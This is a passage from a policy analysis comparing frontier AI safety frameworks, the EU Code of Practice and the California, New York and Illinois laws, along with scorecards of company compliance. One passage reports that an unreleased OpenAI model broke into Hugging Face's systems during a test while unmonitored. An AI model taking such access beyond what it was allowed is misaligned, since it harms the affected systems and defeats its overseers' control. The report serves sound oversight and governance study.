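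Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change: its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for more capable models may be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example of such a safeguard, it cites a RAND report that found the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

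That argument has some force, but any company can make it. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Anthropic can reply that it published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires.

In exchange, the company must now publish a risk report every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case depends largely on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

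#### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and find that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported.

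OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions can reinforce each other. If a third company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would no longer apply because not all of them would have strong safety measures.

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

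Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of reinforcement learning for its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the compute. It also paused training for about two weeks and began rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

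OpenAI went further on September 28 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case, which the Partnership on AI had recommended before development, as a goal to work toward. OpenAI was still drafting the framework that would turn these ideas into rules.

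### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Code's Safety and Security chapter supplies it. A provider that signs the Code writes a safety framework, identifies the risks of each model, tests for them, applies safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the model goes on the market, the provider explains this decision in a report to the AI Office.

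The order of the steps is similar to that in the company frameworks, but providers have less freedom within each step. According to the extract that METR reproduces, they must define measurable capability tiers for every systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches a company's highest tier, the company must therefore define a new one. Anthropic's early policy shows why this matters. It left the safeguards for more advanced models largely undefined. The company hoped to define them later, but in 2026 it changed its approach instead.

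The Code also covers more harms than most companies chose to cover on their own. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, providers must consider large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. The broader scope affected OpenAI, which no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework but published a second document for Europe and California that covers "harmful manipulation".

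After release, providers keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They must restrict or withdraw a model if its risk becomes unacceptable.

### Two broader codes and a narrower proposal

The G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, with eleven actions for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should test their systems internally and with independent outsiders before release, then watch for misuse and share information about incidents afterward. Other actions concern marking AI-generated content, protecting personal data and intellectual property, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The code rules out systems that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, but sets no thresholds for what counts as substantial.

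Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) explains how to put such principles into practice. It adapts the general risk guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, to large foundation models. Like the Partnership on AI's guidance, it distinguishes minimum steps from additional good practice. At minimum, a developer should set limits on the risk it will tolerate, look for foreseeable misuse, use red teams, and check all this again at every major decision about whether to continue or stop.

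Two of Barrett and colleagues' minimum steps fill gaps in the company frameworks. First, a developer should track important risks even when it can't yet measure them, whereas a threshold is useful only for a risk that somebody can test. Second, each company in the chain should take on the tasks for which it has the best information or ability. In the earlier example of the persuasive sales assistant, the adapter would be responsible for retesting the model after fine-tuning, because only the adapter knew what it had changed.

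Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, proposed in 2025, is much shorter. It is a recommendation to lawmakers, separate from the company's own policy, and would require only the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. CSIS counts it among the lightest frameworks and is surprised that the proposal omits security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

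### The frameworks side by side

CSIS compared nine frameworks in 2026: six US state laws and bills, the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine include a safety framework, publication of at least part of it, an assessment of each model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. Nearly all also require security measures, and most protect employees who report dangers.

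The frameworks differ in scope. The EU's rules cover more models than the US laws do because their compute threshold is lower. The current US laws focus on catastrophes, defined as at least 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the law, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the EU's rules, a single death can count as a serious incident. Most of the frameworks place duties only on developers, but California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and the operators of large computing clusters.

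The Partnership on AI was not part of that comparison. The table adds its guidance for frontier models, the company frameworks and the two broader codes:

| | Partnership on AI | Seoul | Company frameworks | EU Code | Hiroshima | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition used | Well beyond the state of the art | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Mostly dangerous capabilities | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | "Most advanced" systems | Large, state-of-the-art foundation models |
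| Harms covered | Severe misuse, bias, labor, environment | Severe risks each company identifies | Mostly weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation, rights | Weapons, hacking, bias, privacy, democracy | From individual rights to catastrophes |
| Outside testing | Baseline before release | Outside red teaming; other tests "as appropriate" | Varies | Required, with exceptions | Encouraged | Audits where appropriate |
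| Models used only internally | Eight of 22 guidelines | Assessment during training "as appropriate" | Varies; OpenAI requires safeguards at Critical | Assessment during development if meant for the EU market | Testing during development | Checks at each major stage |
| Open models | Restricted access first | No separate rules | No shared rule | No exemption at this level of risk | No separate rules | Staged release as a safeguard |
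| Incident reporting | Critical incidents, no deadline | None | Not a common element | Within 2 to 15 days | Sharing encouraged | Part of general reporting |
| Decommissioning | Criteria to restrict, suspend or retire | None after release | Not a common element | Restriction or withdrawal | None | Means to deactivate |

The differences that would most change a developer's plans concern the harms it tests for, its duties during internal use, and outside testing. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is unusually good at changing people's political opinions, and its developer uses it in-house for three months before selling it in Europe.

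Most companies test for weapons and hacking, so if the developer followed only the most common practice, it might never discover the model's talent for persuasion. Google DeepMind does track harmful manipulation. The EU Code requires providers to look for it, and the Partnership on AI gives unusual persuasiveness as an example of a risk to watch for early. The choice of harms determines which specialists the developer hires and which tests it must build, so it can't easily start testing for another harm in the week before launch.

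During the three months of internal use, the Partnership would not ask the developer to monitor the model. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than those it has already analyzed, but this promise would not cover persuasive ability. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and it no longer assigns levels to persuasion. Under most of these frameworks, the developer would therefore have few specific duties when using the model on its own staff.

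Before the European launch, the developer would also need to find outside testers and give them time with the model. The Seoul signatories also promise outside red teaming, but their commitments don't require it before each release or specify how much access testers should get. The stricter European requirement caused a heated debate.

### The dispute over outside evaluation

The AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external evaluation of their models. The Code goes further and generally requires external evaluation. According to CSIS, a provider can skip it only if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the provider can't find suitable experts.

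Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. The objection is legally serious, because a code meant to explain a law shouldn't add duties to it, but it doesn't settle whether outside testing is a good idea. On that question, companies can point to the lack of well-established organizations and procedures for the work, which Anthropic notes when describing its own plans for outside review. Anthropic calls its effort an experiment.

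Bengio, who chaired the group that worked on the Code's technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company that sets a threshold, designs the test and interprets the result has a commercial interest at every stage. Even if nobody cheats, staff who have worked on a launch for months may find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous result more convincing.

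The Hugging Face breach shows that a company can also be wrong without such pressure over a launch. OpenAI misjudged an unreleased model, and outsiders with less information might have misjudged it too. But a second team would probably have tried different methods, and each additional method improves the chance of finding a dangerous ability.

Anthropic's policy offers weaker outside scrutiny. It requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models didn't yet require one, though it was running pilots. The company's oversight trust has since gained the power to request a review at any time.

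The rules for these reviews are strict. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they may publish their criticism. But they examine the company's report, not necessarily the model, whereas under the EU Code outsiders test the model itself. Anthropic's reviewers can therefore catch a bad inference or an unjustified omission, but they may not notice an ability that the company's own tests missed.

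The Code's exceptions could weaken this advantage. The exemption for similar models reasonably spares minor updates weeks of new testing, but a model can be closely related to an older one and still be far more capable, as OpenAI's o1 appears to have been compared with GPT-4o. A sensible provider would run its own tests before claiming similarity, which again leaves the first judgement to the company. The exception for a lack of experts is unavoidable while so few exist, but it applies most often in the areas where the least is known.

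U.S. lawmakers have also been divided. California and New York both dropped a requirement for outside evaluation before passing their laws, while Illinois kept one. Bengio's side has the better argument, provided that the testers get enough time. A hurried test can understate a model's abilities, as one may have done with Mythos Preview, and a company can then receive a certificate even though the test revealed little about its model.

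### Does agreement show good practice?

CSIS suggests that nine frameworks from different countries include the same four measures because they developed side by side between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups involved in each. The agreement therefore may not show that the measures work. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, who helped introduce the term "foundation model", worked on both the Code and the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned.

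The overlap extends to frameworks outside the CSIS comparison. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the Berkeley profile, praised the Seoul commitments in his role as a safety adviser to xAI, which had signed them. METR's founder also welcomed them. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that it had hoped such policies would shape later laws. The frameworks are closer to a series of revisions by a connected group of people than to independent work.

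SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer state bills includes that requirement. An early version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, but the final version does not. CSIS attributes these omissions partly to industry opposition and calls the remaining measures the "minimum common denominator" that the participants could accept. The fact that these measures survived is good evidence that large companies can accept them, but only weak evidence that they prevent disasters.

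A small group can agree and still be right, and some direct evidence supports the shared procedure. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it has used since May 2025. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its framework required it to. Both accounts come from the companies, but in each case a rule written in advance appears to have changed what the developer did.

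The evidence is less encouraging for thresholds, and the rest of the procedure depends on them. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but a less cautious developer could have treated the same results as permission to continue.

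Convergence lets a company reuse much of the work from one safety framework in the next jurisdiction, but the saving is limited. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's legal document and its own policy may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal document depends on compute thresholds and the policy does not, so a model can fall under one and not the other.

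## Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

No court enforces the Partnership on AI's guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria or the Seoul commitments. A company that ignores them risks only the reactions of others. Fellow members could expel it, critics could publicize its record, and customers, investors or employees could leave. Lawmakers could also replace the voluntary guidance with binding rules.

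### What can hold a company to its word

The Forum's members must meet its entry requirements, and they have signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information. It did not say which firms had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

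It is unclear whether the Forum or the Partnership has ever penalized a member over safety. Member companies hold every seat on the Forum's board, so competitors would have to judge one another.

The record is clearer for the Seoul commitments, which have no membership rules. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 10, 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have done so and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more, IBM and Samsung, published something narrower. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* shows no signatories removed, but its last recorded update was three days before the deadline. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still counted Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as signatories without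 a published framework.

The Partnership relies more on public comparison. Its 2026 transparency report covers 13 providers. Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that the researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and looked for 19 activities, grouped into four practices, such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. A few leading companies are working out what to share and how, while the rest have been slow. The public now knows more than ever about how people use these models, but does not know how often the models cause harm.

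Customers, investors and employees can also put pressure on companies, though none of the three bodies controls these groups. Customers seem to influence how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as nine others for openness about what goes into building a model. Four companies are a small sample, but interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) likewise found that developers often give disclosure a low priority unless it helps them sell a product or comply with a regulation.

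There is less evidence about investors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that investors could use safety ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, but this suggestion is not evidence that anyone has changed an investment because of the ratings.

Employees know the most about a company's conduct but can find it hard to speak out about it. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. The institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company. In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind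 have signed it, but none of those companies' leaders have.

### Looking for users of the Partnership's guidance

When the Partnership on AI released its guidance in October 2023, Joelle Pineau of Meta called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for releasing models openly, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called it "unique in its depth and scope." People at IBM and Intel also welcomed it. All four had served on the Partnership's board, and none said that their company followed the guidance or planned to.

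The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a catalogue of AI tools in which users can describe their experience. Its entry for the Partnership on AI's guidance lists no use cases. Web searches also found no companies that had adopted the guidance and no case studies of its use. The searches did not check system cards, where a developer would be most likely to cite it.

The Partnership does collect this kind of evidence for other projects. Supporters of its framework on synthetic media submit case studies, such as *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. For foundation models, the Partnership's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* builds on the deployment guidance and collects over 70 examples of how organizations record their models' effects. These examples show that companies do some of what the guidance recommends, but not that they do it because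 of the guidance.

Providers can follow the guidance without telling anyone, so the absence of public evidence doesn't show that they ignore it. Staff at technology companies also helped write the guidance, so parts of it probably describe what their employers already did.

Outsiders can still check whether companies do what the guidance asks, whatever their reasons. The Partnership's baseline for frontier models includes reporting energy use and emissions, which companies mostly don't do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* found that 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shared little or no information about the environmental or social impact of their models.

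### Five scorecards

Two studies tested whether companies had kept particular promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of July 2023. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments shortly after the February 2025 deadline, mainly on whether they had published the required policy and how specific it was.

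SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, compared 12 published safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, including how the company looks for unknown risks and whether an executive is responsible for them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data. It scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale, each for one flagship model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

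The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to June 3, 2026. The Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Scorecard | Best result | Typical result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Average of 54% | Security of model weights, 17% on average |
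| The Midas Project, Seoul commitments | Anthropic, B− | Ten of 16 had not met every part | Six companies with an F |
| Stelling and colleagues, safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median of 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | IBM, 95 out of 100 | Average of 40 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Median of D− (0.88) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

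The figure for weight security comes from a conference abstract of the White House study, which gives the overall average as 52%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores in the table predate that update and don't reflect Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

The trend is mixed. The average score on the transparency index has fallen 18 points from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may come from changes in which companies and practices the index covers. On the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. No company scored above C+ in either edition.

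### What the scores measure

Most of these scores are based on companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they give a criterion 0% if a company doesn't mention it and 75% if the company addresses it in substantial detail. They also give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider." A company that tests every model for months but mentions this in one vague sentence could therefore get 10%, while one that never carries out its detailed plan could get 75%. The researchers acknowledge both problems and add that a company could score well for setting thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model.

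Companies' rankings can depend on what the rater counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained firmer promises. AI Lab Watch, which also covered research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The low score for weight security in the White House study is especially hard to interpret, because a company that protects its weights well has a good reason not to publish how. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies' spending on weight security because they rarely disclose it.

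The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered not only policies but also test results, lawsuits and other reported incidents, and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies completed. But they could not verify what companies said about themselves, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

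Several of the raters also have a position on regulation. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include support for the superintelligence ban and engagement with safety laws, so a company can lose marks for its political positions as well as its safety practices. One of the institute's reviewers leads Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. SaferAI's founder told TIME in 2024 that its ratings were meant to "fill a hole" until governments did their own assessments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is meant to show where "more aggressive policy interventions" are necessary. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on that index and on the White House study, also worked on the EU's Code of Practice.

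SaferAI also has a more direct conflict of interest. It disclosed that it had helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that SaferAI later ranked third out of twelve.

These positions make it more important that readers can check the scores, though they don't make the scores wrong. SaferAI's scores are the easiest to check because it published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its reviewers' comments but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

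### xAI's late framework

xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025. It set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed it. The Midas Project noticed, and the story reached the technology press through Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

It is unclear whether xAI ever explained the delay. Its closest response was to publish the final framework in August. By then it had released a new model, Grok 4, without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues note that the final framework omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests.

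The watchdog's attention may have helped get the document published, but the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect the same month, August 2025. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, which calls for a safety framework. An outsider can't tell which pressure mattered more, and despite both, the published document did not keep the draft's thresholds.

### Change before the law, or only where it was cheap

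The first voluntary company safety framework appeared in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's legal duties took effect. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), citing the Midas Project's tracker, reports that six of the 16 original signatories had fully met the Seoul commitments by the deadline and four had partly met them. Supporters of voluntary commitments told the newsletter Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that such commitments are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules, which is roughly what happened with safety frameworks.

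It is harder to show that the promises caused the change. Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reports that companies did more red teaming and watermarking in the year after the White House commitments, but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Companies have their own reasons to do both. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous answers is bad for business.

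Companies may also have made some of this progress because they expected new laws. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A framework written in 2025 or 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that companies follow voluntary guidance than one written in 2023.

Companies have done less where following the guidance would slow them down, make them disclose more or reduce their control. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run a trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do serious harm. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve frameworks gave internal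 auditors no role.

A promise to pause demands more of a company than any other voluntary commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Even if Anthropic is right that a company achieves little by pausing alone, a voluntary promise to pause is still least reliable when competition is strongest.

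Cost only partly explains which commitments companies keep. Six Seoul signatories still hadn't published a framework, although doing so costs little. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra under its own framework, and that was presumably expensive. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, because the industry as a whole has little incentive either way.

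The five Forum members that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers fit this pattern, since all of them ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. On this evidence, voluntary guidance has most influenced the habits of companies that were already willing to follow it, and public comparison has pushed some others to do the minimum.

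Many companies could do more by adopting practices that other AI companies have already put in writing. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, though it would still fall well short of the standards they took from aviation and nuclear power.

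## Legal enforcement in Europe and the United States

When California's legislature passed SB 53, it noted that the leading AI developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. The law requires these frameworks and penalizes developers that don't comply. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that a state can enforce. New York and Illinois have copied most of the law. The European Union instead set duties by statute first, and independent experts then drafted a code on how to meet them.

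### How a published promise becomes a duty

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside testers, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using a model internally, but the developer decides what to commit to on each. One company could promise two weeks of outside testing before each release, while another could promise only to consider outside testing. The state can penalize a company that doesn't comply with its own framework.

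A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in its own policy in February 2026, if it changed its framework before breaking the pledge and explained why.

Penalizing developers for breaking the commitments in their frameworks could encourage them to make fewer and vaguer commitments. New York's legislature may have had this problem in mind, because its version of the law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle ten subjects, while California's requires them to describe only how they "approach" the same ten.

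SB 53 also imposes duties that do not depend on the company's own promises. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

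### From a broken promise to a fine

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework that outsiders will test every frontier model for two weeks before release. A rival announces a launch, so the developer releases its own model after four days of outside testing. Nobody is hurt, but the developer has failed to comply with its framework.

The public might learn of this from the transparency report, which must summarize the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If the company reports four days, anyone can compare the report with the framework. If it claims two weeks, it has probably committed a second violation by making a false statement. But it could also write only that "independent experts tested the model", which might satisfy the act without revealing that the testing was ten days short.

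An employee could then report the breach to the attorney general. SB 53 forbids retaliation, and once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on the launch team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also exclude the outside testers, who know exactly how long they had, because they aren't the developer's employees.

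The Office of Emergency Services might never learn of the breach, because it receives reports of incidents and none has occurred. The act doesn't give it or the attorney general any special power to inspect a model, so an investigation would depend on the attorney general's ordinary powers. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million.

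The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue receives in less than an hour. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A developer that cut short the tests of four models might face four penalties, but even $4 million is small compared with the value of launching on time. The lawsuit itself may be a better deterrent, since it would put the company's internal messages about the decision before a court and probably in the newspapers.

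Smaller developers face even less risk, because the penalty section applies only to large ones. The same is true in New York and Illinois, so all three states impose duties on small frontier developers without attaching a civil penalty.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the act close to California's. Illinois followed in July.

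The three statutes differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents, who receives the reports, and whether anyone checks the company's claims:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
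| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Brings lawsuits | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file | Every year; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
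| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

If the developer in the example cut its testing short in 2028, and each state counted one violation, it could owe $3 million in total. If it did so again the next year, it could owe another $7 million.

New York is distinctive in having a dedicated regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office whose costs are split among large developers and gives it authority to write rules, so the state can fill gaps in its law without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own.

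#### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also highlights.

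The auditor sees unredacted documents but may have to read them on the company's premises without copying them or taking notes. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy.

An auditor would probably notice that the developer in the example had allowed four days of testing instead of two weeks. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking this. But the auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model. If a developer promised one day of outside testing and delivered it, the auditor could approve its conduct even though one day was far too short. The Illinois requirement is a real improvement on self-reporting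 but a much weaker safeguard than the independent model evaluations in the EU's Code.

### SB 53's first year

No penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, but that doesn't show that developers complied. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them, with companies' names removed, isn't due until January 1, 2027. The attorney general must start publishing a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same date.

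Early assessments of SB 53 therefore deal more with its design than its results. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to avoid regulating too early, which may entrench bad policy, or too late, which may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions in the meantime and produces evidence for later laws.

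Ziosi and co-authors also find that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, get the government enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Two of them have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law, one to the Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic. Their call for better incident reporting is nonetheless persuasive, because the incidents of summer 2026 showed how little the law requires developers to report.

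California has begun to create the missing means of verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and a court may consider their findings if someone later sues the developer. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

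Governor Newsom went further on November 18, proposing mandatory outside oversight, state emergency authority to shut down AI systems, and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Lawmakers introduced bills on several of these subjects when the new legislative session opened in December. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the following January, and that an urgency clause, which would bring a law into force sooner, needs a two-thirds vote. Without one, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028.

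### The European system

The EU's AI Act directly requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission and meet the further safety duties described in the Code of Practice. These duties began on August 2, 2025, though providers had two more years to comply for models already on the market.

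Signing the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, so a signatory that departs from it hasn't automatically broken the law. Signing doesn't give a company immunity either. The practical benefit of signing is that the Commission can focus on whether the company follows the Code, instead of examining a different system for each provider. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

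Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties as a signatory but must show that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information.

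#### What the Commission can do

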